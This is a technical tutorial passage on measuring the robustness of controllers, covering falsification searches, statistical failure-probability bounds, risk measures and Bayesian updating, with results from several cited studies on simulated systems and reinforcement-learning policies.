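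Low similarity doesn't always indicate danger. With a = 0.5, the example returns to its target faster than nominal, which lowers the similarity by changing the shape of the run. Symmetry can also mislead the comparison. Runs from 0.8 and −0.8 are equally bad, but comparing one with the other under nominal conditions gives a similarity of −1, so the evaluator has to compare runs that start on the same side.

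### Results on six systems

The 2024 experiments covered six simulated systems. The deviations included the masses and the force in Cart-Pole, wind and gravity for a lunar lander, steering and speed multipliers for two cars, the behaviour of the vehicle ahead for a cruise control, and flow rates for a water tank. Each method ran three times on each system. The one-layer and two-layer searches both had 10,000 simulations per run, which the two-layer search divided into 100 inner searches of 100 simulations each.

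The table gives the normalised distance to the nearest failure, with the total number of failures found in brackets.

| System | One layer | Two layers | Two layers with heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | 0.300 (90) | 0.285 (69) | 0.256 (79) |
| LunarLander | none found | 0.026 (74) | 0.020 (84) |
| CarCircle | 0.143 (11) | 0.102 (22) | 0.068 (57) |
| CarRun | 0.191 (25) | 0.161 (68) | 0.156 (109) |
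| Cruise control | not possible | 0.110 (43) | 0.138 (110) |
| Water tank | 0.299 (300) | 0.296 (54) | 0.319 (45) |

The effect of the search method is clearest in LunarLander. Three one-layer runs with a combined budget of 30,000 simulations found no failure, although one existed at a distance of 0.020. For the cruise control, the one-layer tool could not represent the required parameters.

The heuristic found a nearer failure in four systems but did worse on the cruise control and the water tank. On the water tank, its nearest failure was even farther than the one-layer search's. Some differences are small, and with only three runs per method they may be due to chance. An evaluator can run several methods and report the smallest distance any of them finds.

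The number of failures found is a poor measure of how well a search works. The one-layer search found 300 failures in the water tank, but none with a deviation smaller than 0.299. Zhang and colleagues explain that the two-layer search spends more of its trials near the edge of the tolerated set, where failures can be rare.

### Falsifiers since 2024

Most later tools search for a failing run of one fixed system, which is the task of the inner search. The ARCH-COMP competition compares these tools every year, and its test systems include neural-network controllers for a levitating magnet and a steam condenser.

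*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) uses a language model to propose each trial. It compares this method with random sampling and with the best tool from the 2025 competition. For the four requirements below, that tool was FReaK, which fits a simpler model to simulated runs and searches that model for failures. The table shows how many of ten attempts found a failure and, in brackets, the average number of simulations in the successful attempts.

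| Requirement | FReaK | Language model | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car stays below a set speed | 10 (4.8) | 10 (1.0) | 0 |
| Car stays in first gear for a minimum time | 10 (8.7) | 0 | 1 (923) |
| Magnet settles near its set position | 10 (2.0) | 1 (97) | 10 (38.6) |
| Condenser pressure stays in a narrow band | 10 (45.1) | 0 | 0 |

The car must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds. Full throttle takes it to 120.2, so only inputs very close to full throttle can break this requirement, and random sampling never found one. The language model could infer from the names "throttle", "brake" and "speed" that full throttle was the input to try. When the prompt left out these names and the requirement, a smaller model needed 25.2 simulations on average and failed in one of ten attempts. When the prompt included them, it needed 1.4 simulations on average and always succeeded.

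As in the example, the STL value gives little guidance on the gear requirement, because gears are whole numbers and the value stays at fixed levels. On the magnet, random sampling did better than the language model. The language model was limited to 100 simulations, against up to 1,500 for the other tools, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, since random sampling needed only 38.6 on average.

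Other tools replace or supplement the STL value. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes ATheNA, which combines the STL value with a score that engineers write for each requirement. For the first-gear requirement, ATheNA's developers gave the STL value a weight of zero, leaving only their own score, which rewards a particular pattern of throttle and brake. They wrote their scores by studying how the model works, so the approach suits evaluators who can look inside the simulator. CRLFal, new in 2026, trains a reinforcement-learning agent to cause failures and rewards each step according to how much it contributes to a violation.

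For neural-network controllers, *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes another two-loop search. The outer loop chooses promising inputs using measures of how thoroughly the tests have exercised the network. The inner loop changes those inputs slightly to lower the STL value. The coverage measures can lead the search to unfamiliar behaviour even where the STL value is flat.

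When one simulation takes hours, a falsifier can search a faster approximation instead. ARIsTEO fits an approximation to a few runs, looks for failures in it and repeats each one on the original simulator. If the original doesn't fail, the tool uses the result to improve the approximation. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) fits a neural network to data from experiments, turns the network into a formula and uses optimal control to look for a failing run. A failure found in an approximation bounds the original system's radius only if the original fails too.

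### Searching for boundaries between behaviours

An autonomous underwater vehicle can complete its mission, return early to save fuel or hit an obstacle. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the Range Adversarial Planning Tool (RAPT) to find where a vehicle's behaviour changes from one of these outcomes to another. *Search-Based Testing Methods for Evaluating the Resilience of Autonomous Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Mullins, Stankiewicz and Huntley, 2019) calls such a place a *performance boundary*. In one simulated mission, moving an obstacle's coordinate from 0.80 to 0.79 changed the outcome from a collision to an early return.

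The engineer specifies what can vary, such as obstacle positions and currents, and how to score a run. RAPT first fits a model to the results so far and uses it to choose new scenarios. It favours scenarios that are far from earlier trials and where the predicted results vary strongly. In the second stage, it groups the scenarios by result and pairs neighbours from different groups. In each pair, a small change in conditions leads to a large change in the result.

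RAPT doesn't measure distance from a nominal point, but an evaluator can measure it afterwards. The failing scenario closest to the nominal point gives an upper bound on the radius. The pairs also show where the boundary lies in other directions, which a search for the nearest failure may not explore.

Randomness makes the boundaries between success and failure harder to find. Mullins and colleagues generated 40,000 scenarios and ran each one ten times, with varying currents and navigation drift. The same scenario could succeed in one run and fail in the next. As they increased the drift, the boundaries widened until RAPT classified the whole test space as a boundary.

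Mullins and colleagues got more stable boundaries by grouping runs by continuous measurements, such as the closest distance to a waypoint. These boundaries stayed the same even when the drift was so strong that the vehicle consistently missed its target. They conclude that the vehicle's navigation was unreliable but its decision-making was stable.

The two kinds of boundary have different uses. In one pair of runs, the vehicle made the same decisions, though one run touched a forbidden area. An engineer studying the vehicle's decisions might ignore that pair, but it counts when measuring a robustness radius because one run broke the requirement.

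### Tightening the bound

Once a search has found a failure, an evaluator can often find one closer to the nominal point by *bisection*. The evaluator tests the midpoint between the nominal point and the failure, keeps the half that passes at its inner end and fails at its outer end, and repeats. Bisection needs only a pass or fail result from each test, so it works even where the STL value is flat.

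Suppose a search finds a failure in the example at a = 1.3 and w = 0.2, a Euclidean distance of 0.36 from the nominal point. Ten bisection steps along the line between the two points reduce the distance to 0.164. The true radius is 0.156, and the remaining gap comes from the direction of the line, which bisection cannot change. If the inner search misses a failure at one of the midpoints, the final bound would be larger than necessary but still valid, because the simulator did fail at the outer end of the interval.

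### Reporting a failure or an empty search

Once the search finds a failure, the report can state a definite bound, such as "in this simulator, the Euclidean radius is at most 0.164, because the run from x = 0.8 fails at a = 1.137 and w = 0.091". The report should give the norm and scaling, the starting state, the disturbance over time and any random seed, so that others can repeat the run. In ARCH-COMP, participants similarly submit the inputs that caused each failure, and an organiser confirms that these inputs break the requirement.

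A search that finds no failure gives no lower bound on the radius, even with a large budget. The LunarLander result shows that a different search may find a failure close by. According to *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025), falsifiers based on path planning become less effective when failures make up only a small part of the state space.

The evaluator should report what the search did, for instance "10,000 simulations with CMA-ES found no failure for a up to 1.1 and w up to 0.1, in runs of five time units". The report should also give the simulator version, the lowest STL value found and the number of restarts. Random samples from a stated distribution can support a confidence bound on the failure probability, but the usual formulas for that bound don't apply to an optimiser's trials, because each trial depends on earlier results.

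An evaluator can test a search by introducing a known failure. In the example, the motor could be weakened to 0.79, just below the 0.8 needed to hold the system at x = 0.8. If the search still finds no failures, its earlier empty result deserves little confidence. Finding the failure is some evidence that the search works, but other failures may be harder to find.

### Checking a failure on the real system

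A search in a simulator may find failures that would not occur in the real system and miss others that would. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compared two learned controllers on laboratory hardware. The one trained on an accurate model worked without adjustment. The other seemed successful in simulation but was brittle in the laboratory, largely because its model left out damping. Searching that simulator for longer would not have revealed the problem.

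Before a physical test, the evaluator should repeat the failing run with a smaller time step and, if possible, in a more detailed simulator. This can reveal failures caused only by numerical errors. Engineers must also be able to reproduce the deviation in the physical test. They can add a weight to a robot or scale its motor commands in software, but they cannot easily change gravity.

The physical test should start well inside the tolerated set and increase the deviation in small steps, with a safe way to stop the system. At each step, engineers can compare the recorded run with the simulated one, using a measurement that changes before the system fails. In the example, the time the system takes to go from x = 0.8 to x = 0.5 would work. It has already doubled at a = 1.2 and reaches 3.11 time units at a = 1.24, while the STL value hasn't changed.

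If the real system breaks the requirement, the measured deviation is an upper bound on that system's own radius. A single passing run doesn't prove that the system tolerates the deviation, because another starting state or disturbance might cause a failure. RAPT's boundary pairs can help engineers choose which of these tests are worth running, because they identify conditions where a small change is likely to affect the result.

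## Estimating the probability of failure by sampling

To estimate how often a controller would fail in use, an evaluator samples conditions at random. The share of a falsifier's trials that fail is not a valid estimate, because a falsifier picks each trial to provoke a failure. Random sampling requires no equations, and the number of runs required does not grow with the number of uncertain conditions.

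### From runs to an upper bound

The procedure has five steps:

1. State a distribution for everything that varies, such as the starting state, the system's parameters and the disturbances.
2. Fix the number of runs N and the highest acceptable failure probability.
3. Draw the conditions for each run independently, and reset the simulator between runs.
4. Count the runs k that break the requirement.
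5. Compute an upper bound on the failure probability p.

Suppose that in the example system a is uniformly distributed between 0.8 and 1.4, the starting state is uniformly distributed between −0.8 and 0.8, and there is no disturbance. A run fails if it starts more than 1/a from zero, the distance at which the motor's full push just cancels the drift. Under these assumptions, 1.4 per cent of runs fail. An evaluator with only a simulator would not know this figure and would have to bound it.

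The *Clopper–Pearson* upper bound is the value of p that solves

Σ C(N, j)·pʲ·(1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ = δ, summed from j = 0 to k,

where C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of N. The left side is the chance of seeing at most k failures if the true probability is p. At 95 per cent confidence, δ is 0.05. If no run fails, the equation becomes (1 − p)ᴺ = δ, so the bound is 1 − δ^(1/N).

A controller that fails 5 per cent of the time has a probability of 0.95⁵⁹ = 0.0485 of completing 59 runs without a failure. That is just under 0.05, so 59 runs without a failure are enough to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure probability is at most 5 per cent, while 58 are not. The table gives the number of runs needed for other limits.

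| Failures observed | At most 5% | At most 1% | At most 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 4,742 |

A 95 per cent confidence level means that if many evaluators followed this procedure, at most 5 per cent of them would get a bound below the true failure probability. It does not mean that this controller has a 95 per cent chance of meeting the limit. That claim would require a Bayesian method and a prior.

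The smallest possible test, 59 runs without a failure, often rejects good controllers. The example controller, whose true failure probability is 1.4 per cent, would pass it only 44 per cent of the time. A test of 234 runs that allows up to six failures gives the same guarantee, and the example controller would pass it about 95 per cent of the time.

The evaluator also has to fix N in advance. Suppose someone plans 59 runs, sees one failure and extends the test to 93 runs, passing the controller if there are no more failures. A controller that fails exactly 5 per cent of the time would pass with probability 7.5 per cent instead of 5, because it has two chances to pass. Sequential tests account for such extensions, but the figures in the table assume a fixed N.

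### Testing several settings at once

An evaluator may want a separate bound for each of several settings, such as every combination of three sensor-noise levels and three motor-noise levels. Each of the nine bounds has up to a 5 per cent chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low can reach 45 per cent.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides δ by the number of settings. With nine settings, δ falls from 0.05 to 0.0056, and the number of clean runs needed to show that the failure probability is at most 5 per cent rises from 59 to 102 per setting. All nine bounds then hold at once with 95 per cent confidence, even if the results for different settings are related. The number of runs per setting grows slowly as settings are added, with 100 settings needing 149 clean runs each.

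Alternatively, the evaluator can draw the setting at random for each run and use 59 runs in total. This bounds the failure probability averaged over all settings, so a controller could pass while failing often at one of them.

### The robustness curve

*Probabilistic Robustness Analysis* (Chen, Zhou and Aravena, 2006) uses a curve to show how quickly a controller gets worse as deviations grow, which a failure probability for a single distribution does not show. For each radius r, the curve gives the share, by volume, of all deviations up to that size for which the controller meets the requirement. The method builds on earlier work by Barmish, Lagoa and Tempo.

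In the example, take all pairs with a within r of 1 and a disturbance bound w up to r. The controller tolerates a pair if 0.8a + w ≤ 1, which gives:

| Radius r | Share tolerated |
|---|---|
| up to 0.11 | 100% |
| 0.15 | 93% |
| 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 44% |
| 1 | 31% |

The curve leaves 100 per cent at the robustness radius, so it contains the worst-case measure as its first point of decline.

The share can also rise again at larger radii, as it might for a drone whose load swings dangerously at only one rope length. Chen and colleagues therefore define the *robustness function* at r as the lowest share at any radius up to r. If deviations never exceed r, and their probability density depends only on their size and never increases with it, the controller meets the requirement with at least that probability, whatever the exact distribution. In the example with r = 0.2, this probability is at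 least 80 per cent.

To avoid running N new simulations at every radius, Chen and colleagues start with the largest set and reuse any sample that also falls in a smaller set, since it counts as a random sample from that set too. On average, estimating the whole curve takes less than 1 + n·ln λ times as many simulations as estimating a single point, where n is the number of uncertain parameters and λ is the largest radius divided by the smallest. With two parameters and radii from 0.1 to 1, this bound is about 5.6, even if the curve has thousands of points.

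### Can the smaller margin belong to the better controller?

Chen and colleagues compare two controllers for a system with the transfer function q/(s − p). The nominal values are p = −10 and q = 50, and each can change by up to r. The controller must keep the system stable. Controller A is 4000/(s + 40), and controller B is a constant gain of 10.

A keeps the system stable for every deviation up to 49.6, and B for every deviation up to 46.4. An evaluator who looked only at these margins would choose A. But A has a second way to fail that its margin does not reveal, because the loop is unstable whenever p exceeds 40, whatever the value of q. Once r passes 50, this removes a whole strip of the set, while B loses stability only where q is below p/10. Their formulas give the following shares:

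| Radius r | A stable | B stable |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 100% | 100% |
| 49 | 100% | 99.6% |
| 60 | 84% | 92.5% |
| 100 | 56% | 76% |

B is slightly worse in a narrow range and much better beyond it. Designers rarely know how much of the real variation lies within a given radius, so Chen and colleagues recommend comparing controllers over a wide range of radii.

There are still good reasons to use worst-case margins. Parameters such as p and q often stay fixed for the life of a machine, so if deviations up to 49 are equally likely, about one machine in 230 with controller B is unstable every time it runs. The worst-case margin also requires no assumption about how deviations are distributed, unlike the percentages in the table. Real deviations may cluster in the corner where B fails, and an attacker who can choose the deviation would pick one there.

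Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007) argue in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control* that worst-case designs, like probabilistic ones, carry risk. For some problems, a conventional worst-case solution exists only if the designer leaves feasible cases out of the uncertainty set. In their view, these omitted cases often pose a greater risk than the one a designer openly accepts in a probabilistic design.

The choice depends on which operating conditions the engineer can limit. A drone operator can weigh every package and refuse those above 2 kg, so a guarantee for all loads up to 2 kg covers every flight. The operator cannot limit the wind, so a controller that fails abruptly just beyond its wind margin is a poor choice, even if that margin is slightly larger than another controller's.

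### How bad the worst runs are

A failure count treats a run that exceeds its limit by a millimetre the same as one that ends in a crash. In *Risk Verification of Stochastic Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Cleaveland, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) instead measure the margin of every run by computing its STL robustness value ρ. They define Z = −ρ, so a positive Z means a violation, and summarise the distribution of Z with two measures from finance.

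The *value-at-risk* at level β is the smallest number that Z does not exceed with probability β. The *conditional value-at-risk* is the average of Z over the worst 1 − β of runs. Under nominal conditions in the example, Z equals the starting distance minus 0.9. With random starts, the value-at-risk at level 0.9 is 0.72 − 0.9 = −0.18, so nine runs in ten stay at least 0.18 inside the limit. The conditional value-at-risk, averaged over the worst tenth of runs, is −0.14.

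The failure rate is 1.4 per cent if a instead varies between 0.8 and 1.4. The value-at-risk is still −0.18, because the failures all lie beyond the ninetieth percentile. The conditional value-at-risk rises above 3 for runs of five time units, because failing runs diverge exponentially. It thus reflects failures that the value-at-risk does not, but it depends heavily on run length.

An evaluator can bound the value-at-risk by the same counting argument. The chance that 29 independent runs all fall below the ninetieth percentile is 0.9²⁹ = 0.047, so the highest Z among them is an upper bound on that percentile with 95 per cent confidence. Bounding the conditional value-at-risk also requires a known maximum for Z, since a few extremely bad runs could raise the average without appearing in the sample. In the example, the evaluator would have to cut off Z at some value.

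Cleaveland and colleagues tested six neural-network controllers for a one-tenth-scale racing car that turns a corner in a hallway using laser distance readings. They simulated each controller 50,000 times with each of three sensor models: the one used in training, one that loses five of the 21 laser rays, and one learned from real recordings. The table shows three of the controllers at level 0.9.

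| Controller | Value-at-risk, training sensor | Value-at-risk, lost rays | Conditional value-at-risk, lost rays | Value-at-risk, learned sensor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.091 | 0.111 | 0.152 | 0.122 |
| 4 | −0.091 | 0.026 | 0.106 | 0.106 |
| 6 | −0.050 | 0.030 | 0.078 | 0.055 |

Controller 1 looked best with the training sensor but was the worst of the six with the learned sensor. When rays were lost, controller 4 had the lowest value-at-risk at the ninetieth percentile, but controller 6 had a lower average over its worst runs and did better with the learned sensor. The average over the worst runs was a better predictor of performance with the learned sensor than the value-at-risk.

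In a second case, an underwater vehicle had to stay within a range of distances from a pipeline, or return to that range promptly. In a detailed simulator, one controller had a value-at-risk of −6.0 but a conditional value-at-risk of 8.8, so its worst runs were far outside the requirement. Each controller had only 300 runs, while Cleaveland and colleagues' formula for bounding the value-at-risk needs nearly 900 at this level and confidence, so the figures from this simulator are better treated as estimates than as bounds.

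They also prove that if a change to the system never moves a run by more than Δ, either risk measure rises by at most Δ. In practice, this bound was loose. For controller 6 with the learned sensor, adding the largest difference they observed between paired runs gave a bound of 2.84 on the value-at-risk, while the measured value was 0.055.

### Importance sampling for rare failures

Plain sampling needs many runs when failures are rare. Suppose every run of the example starts at 0.8 with a = 1, and a steady disturbance d follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.05. A run fails if d exceeds 0.2, which is four standard deviations above the mean. The failure probability is 0.0000317, or about one run in 32,000. Estimating this probability with a standard error of 10 per cent of its value would take about 3.2 million runs.

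*Importance sampling* draws conditions from a different distribution that produces more failures, and corrects for the difference. Here the evaluator could centre the distribution of d at 0.2, so that half the runs fail, and weight each failing run by the density of d under the real distribution divided by its density under the new one, which is e^(8 − 80d). A failure at d = 0.2 has a weight of 0.00034, and one at d = 0.25 has a weight of 0.000006. The sum of these weights divided by the total number of runs estimates the failure probability. About 450 runs give the same 10 per cent standard error.

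The new distribution has to cover every important way of failing. Suppose half the runs start at −0.8 instead, where failure requires d below −0.2. A distribution centred at 0.2 almost never produces such a value, so the estimate would be about half the true probability. The error would not show in the spread of the weights. Drawing half the disturbances around 0.2 and half around −0.2 would fix this.

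A falsifier can find failures on which to centre the new distribution. But if the search misses a group of failures, the estimate will probably miss them too, so the evaluator should repeat the estimate with a wider sampling distribution. The evaluator also needs a different confidence interval, because the Clopper–Pearson bound does not apply to weighted runs.

### An acceptance test for a policy from a vendor

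*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) uses plain sampling as an acceptance test. A vendor supplies a trained policy as a program or an online service. The client can send it observations and receive actions but cannot inspect the network.

A run counts as a failure if it misses its goal or if its total safety cost exceeds a budget of 100. The *unified reliability metric* is the share of runs that reach the goal within that budget. It uses both criteria because a robot that falls over immediately has little time to break a safety rule, and one that ignores safety may always reach its goal.

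GS and colleagues tested four policies on each of three simulated tasks: a four-legged robot (SafetyAnt), a car (SafetyCar) and a simple moving point (SafetyPointGoal). The policies were trained with PPO and TRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, and with versions of each marked "Lagrangian", which also penalise safety costs in training to try to keep the average cost per run below 25. They ran 10,000 episodes per setting and accepted a policy in a setting if the Clopper–Pearson bound on its failure probability was at most 5 per cent. The bounds hold jointly over nine noise settings at 90 per cent confidence. The table shows the results without noise, in per cent.

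| Task | Policy | Goal missed | Over safety budget | Either | Upper bound | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyAnt | PPO | 15.6 | 97.5 | 99.1 | 99.3 | no |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 1.6 | 79.7 | 80.9 | 81.8 | no |
| | TRPO | 1.5 | 99.8 | 99.9 | 99.9 | no |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.8 | 1.0 | yes |
| SafetyCar | PPO | 0.0 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 20.4 | no |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1 | 3.7 | 13.7 | 14.5 | no |
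| | TRPO | 0.0 | 19.7 | 19.7 | 20.6 | no |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.6 | 5.1 | no |
| SafetyPointGoal | PPO | 0.0 | 10.6 | 10.6 | 11.3 | no |
| | PPO-Lagrangian | 5.8 | 2.0 | 7.8 | 8.4 | no |
| | TRPO | 0.0 | 12.3 | 12.3 | 13.1 | no |
| | TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.8 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 3.3 | yes |

Safety training helped unevenly. TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest failure rate on every task. On SafetyCar, PPO-Lagrangian went over the safety budget far less often than PPO but missed its goal in a tenth of runs. On SafetyAnt, it still went over budget in four runs out of five. GS and colleagues trained only one policy per algorithm and task, so the results apply to these twelve policies and cannot be used to rank the algorithms.

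The TRPO-Lagrangian policy on SafetyCar missed acceptance by a tenth of a percentage point. Without the correction for nine settings, its bound would be about 4.9 per cent and the policy would pass. An evaluator who decides how many settings to include after seeing the results could therefore change the verdict.

The bound also depends on the safety budget, which is four times the average cost allowed in training. GS and colleagues repeated the calculation with other budgets, under small bounded disturbances to the sensors and actions. With a budget of 25, the bound for TRPO-Lagrangian on SafetyPointGoal, averaged over nine settings, rises from 3.3 to 47.5 per cent.

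### Noise in the sensors and actuators

GS and colleagues then added random noise to the observations, the actions or both. Each could have a noise level of 0, 0.05 or 0.10, scaled to the range of the quantity, which gives the nine settings. The settings with an acceptable bound form what they call the policy's operational design domain. For TRPO-Lagrangian with normally distributed noise, the failure rates were:

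| Task | No noise | Actuator noise 0.10 | Sensor noise 0.05 | Both 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyAnt | 0.8% | 36.0% | 92.0% | 92.5% |
| SafetyCar | 4.6% | 4.4% | 74.1% | 84.2% |
| SafetyPointGoal | 2.9% | 3.0% | 38.9% | 68.2% |

No policy passed on any task with random sensor noise, and safety training did not help. On SafetyPointGoal with both noise levels at 0.10, TRPO-Lagrangian failed more often than plain TRPO, which failed in 37.9 per cent of runs.

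The SafetyAnt results also show why the joint criterion is needed. With sensor noise of 0.05, the share of plain TRPO runs that exceeded the safety budget fell from 99.8 per cent to zero. The policy would have passed a test of safety alone, but it missed its goal in 93.6 per cent of runs.

On SafetyCar, TRPO-Lagrangian failed the test without noise and passed it with actuator noise of 0.05 or 0.10. Its failure rate was close to the acceptance limit in all three settings, so chance differences between samples can decide which settings pass. The noise probably did not improve the policy. An evaluator should treat such a mix of passes and failures as one borderline result.

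A third kind of noise is a bounded attack, which changes each observation or action by at most 0.03 or 0.06. TRPO-Lagrangian passed in all nine settings on SafetyPointGoal and in seven on SafetyAnt. But on SafetyCar, an attack of 0.06 on the sensors left its failure rate at 4.7 per cent, while uniform random noise of 0.05 raised it to 56.2 per cent. A worst-case attack of 0.06 on the same scale should raise the failure rate at least as much as that noise. Either the attack was weak or its scale was different, so these results are not evidence of worst-case robustness.

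GS and colleagues also give a *performance certificate*, a lower bound on the average reward from Hoeffding's inequality:

average − (b − a)·√(ln(1/δ)/(2N)),

where a and b are the lowest and highest possible rewards for a run. With 10,000 runs and the correction for nine settings, the second term is 1.5 per cent of the range b − a. The published figures imply a range of 20,000. On SafetyAnt, this lowers an average reward of 2,863 to a bound of 2,563, which is informative. On SafetyPointGoal, it turns an average of 21.7 into −278. A smaller range would help, provided the evaluator can show that no run can fall outside it.

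### Changes to the car and its surroundings

For SafetyCar, GS and colleagues also multiplied the car's mass and friction by 0.75, 1 or 1.25 in every combination. The failure rates over the nine combinations were:

| Policy | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 18.2% | 21.6% |
| TRPO | 17.4% | 21.9% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.8% | 18.1% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 4.6% | 5.3% |

PPO fails in about one run in five, and this rate hardly changes with mass and friction. An evaluator who measured only the change in failure rate would therefore call PPO robust. PPO-Lagrangian is more sensitive, particularly to low friction, but fails less often than PPO in every combination of mass and friction. TRPO-Lagrangian is the least sensitive and fails least often, although the bound on its failure probability is slightly above 5 per cent in all nine combinations.

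The results of GS and colleagues do not support their description of TRPO-Lagrangian as unreliable when its actions arrive late. The policy passed in seven of twelve delay settings, including all six with delays of two or five time steps. Its average reward fell from 23.4 without delay to 18.6 with a delay of five steps and no noise, so the car may have been slower without being less safe.

### What the bound leaves out

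A bound covers only the distribution that the evaluator sampled. PPO's failure rate on SafetyCar stayed close to 20 per cent under every change in mass and friction, but rose to 90.9 per cent when GS and colleagues made what they call a mild change to the layout of the surroundings. The same change raised TRPO-Lagrangian's rate from 4.6 to 18.9 per cent. More runs with the original layout would have tightened the bound without revealing either increase. The "hard" layout change caused fewer failures than the mild one for all four policies, so an evaluator cannot assume that a test labelled hard also covers easier conditions.

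The bound also assumes that runs are independent. Suppose an evaluator tests ten robots six times each and sees no failures. If failures come from manufacturing faults, all six runs on a robot have the same outcome, and the test contains ten independent results instead of 60. The 95 per cent bound on the share of faulty robots is then 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or 26 per cent, instead of 5 per cent. Simulated runs can also be dependent, for instance if a program reuses random seeds or carries over part of the state after a reset.

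A failure probability also does not show where in the region the failures lie. In the example, 1.4 per cent of runs fail overall, which would satisfy a 5 per cent limit. But every failing run starts more than 0.71 from the target and has *a* above 1.25. A system that always starts at 0.8 would fail in 25 per cent of runs, because *a* exceeds 1.25 in a quarter of them.

Recording the conditions of each failed run can reveal a cluster of failures in one part of the region, which the evaluator can then test separately. If no run fails, these records can't show where failures might occur. After 59 runs without a failure, the controller could still fail every time in a corner of the region that contains almost 5 per cent of the probability.

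## Updating the measure when new behaviour is observed

Operators keep collecting runs after a controller passes its tests, and sometimes the controller does something the evaluator did not expect. How much of the old evidence still applies depends on what has changed since the tests.

| What has changed | Old evidence that still counts | What the evaluator has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | All runs, proofs and measurements | The calculation, with the new runs added |
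| The conditions | Runs in conditions that still occur, and results tied to a stated deviation, such as "fails at a = 1.3" | The distribution of conditions and every figure based on it |
| The controller | Measurements of the physical system, and old failures as test cases | Every bound on the closed loop, unless the evaluator can limit how much its behaviour has changed |

An evaluator who pools runs from before and after a software update is counting runs that the new controller never made. If only the weather has changed, some earlier runs still apply, and discarding them all loses useful data.

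### More runs of the same controller

In *Bayesian inference*, a distribution describes what the evaluator believes about the failure probability p. This distribution is called the *prior* before the runs and the *posterior* after them. Each clean run multiplies the density at p by 1 − p, and each failure multiplies it by p. The evaluator then rescales the density so that the total probability is 1.

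Under a uniform prior, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After 59 clean runs, the posterior chance that p exceeds x is (1 − x)⁶⁰. This equals 0.05 at x = 0.049, so the 95 per cent upper limit on p is 4.9 per cent. The Clopper–Pearson bound from the previous section, which needs no prior, is almost the same, because a uniform prior changes the upper limit exactly as one extra clean run would.

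Suppose that one of the next 20 runs fails. The chance that p exceeds x is now

(1 − x)⁸⁰ + 80x(1 − x)⁷⁹,

and the upper limit rises to 5.8 per cent. Without the failure it would have fallen to 3.7 per cent. It takes 13 more clean runs to bring the limit back to just under 5 per cent.

The posterior depends only on the results, not on when the evaluator planned to stop, so it suits a fleet that runs continuously. But an evaluator who keeps testing until the limit drops below 5 per cent will pass more bad controllers than one who fixes the number of runs in advance.

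### Doubts about the prior

A uniform prior gives a 50 per cent chance that the controller fails in more than half its runs, which few people would believe of a controller that has reached acceptance testing. The limit depends on the prior. With the Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that puts more weight near 0 and 1, the same 59 clean runs give a limit of 3.2 per cent.

*Conservative Bayesian inference* requires only part of a prior from the evaluator and assumes the worst about the rest. Suppose an evaluator who knows similar controllers will commit only to a 70 per cent chance that p is at most 1 per cent. Many priors fit this statement. The method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim the evaluator wants to make, here that p is at most 5 per cent.

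For clean runs, the worst prior puts its 70 per cent at exactly p = 1 per cent, because a lower p would make a clean record more likely. It puts the other 30 per cent just above 5 per cent, where a controller that misses the target has the best chance of a clean record. After n clean runs, the confidence is

0.7·0.99ⁿ / (0.7·0.99ⁿ + 0.3·0.95ⁿ).

For 59 runs this is 96.4 per cent, and no prior that fits the evaluator's statement gives less.

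A failure changes which prior is worst. The worst prior could now put the 70 per cent at p = 0, and since a controller that never fails cannot have produced the failure, the confidence would drop to zero. The evaluator therefore has to set a lower limit on p, such as one failure in 1,000 runs for any controller of this type. The table shows the confidence that p is at most 5 per cent.

| Prior | Before testing | After 59 clean runs | After 79 runs with one failure |
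|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 5% | 95.4% | 91.4% |
| Conservative, with lower limit of 0.1% | 70% | 96.4% | 70% |

Under the conservative prior, one failure cancels the confidence gained from 78 clean runs. The result is sensitive to the lower limit, and a limit of 0.5 per cent would leave the confidence at 90 per cent. The method reduces the choice of prior to two numbers, but the evaluator still has to justify both.

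### Growing a certified region from measurements

New data on an unchanged controller can also enlarge a certified region. *Safe Learning of Regions of Attraction for Uncertain, Nonlinear Systems* (Berkenkamp, Moriconi and colleagues, 2016) describes a method that does this with measurements from the system itself, while keeping the system inside its true region of attraction with high probability.

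They split the closed loop into a known model f and an unknown error g, so that dx/dt = f(x) + g(x). A *Gaussian process* represents g. It gives a best estimate and a standard deviation at every state, and the standard deviation is small near states that the engineers have measured. The method also needs a Lyapunov function V, whose fall along every run proves that the system returns. Because the rate of V depends linearly on g, the Gaussian process gives an estimate and a standard deviation for this rate too. The algorithm repeats four steps:

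1. At every point of a grid over the states, compute an upper limit on the rate of V, which is the estimate plus a multiple √β of the standard deviation.
2. Find the largest level set of V in which this limit is below −Lτ at every grid point. Here τ is the grid spacing and L limits how fast the rate can change between states, so V also falls between the points.
3. Within that level set and a small initial safe set, choose the state with the highest standard deviation and measure the system there.
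4. Update the Gaussian process with the measurement.

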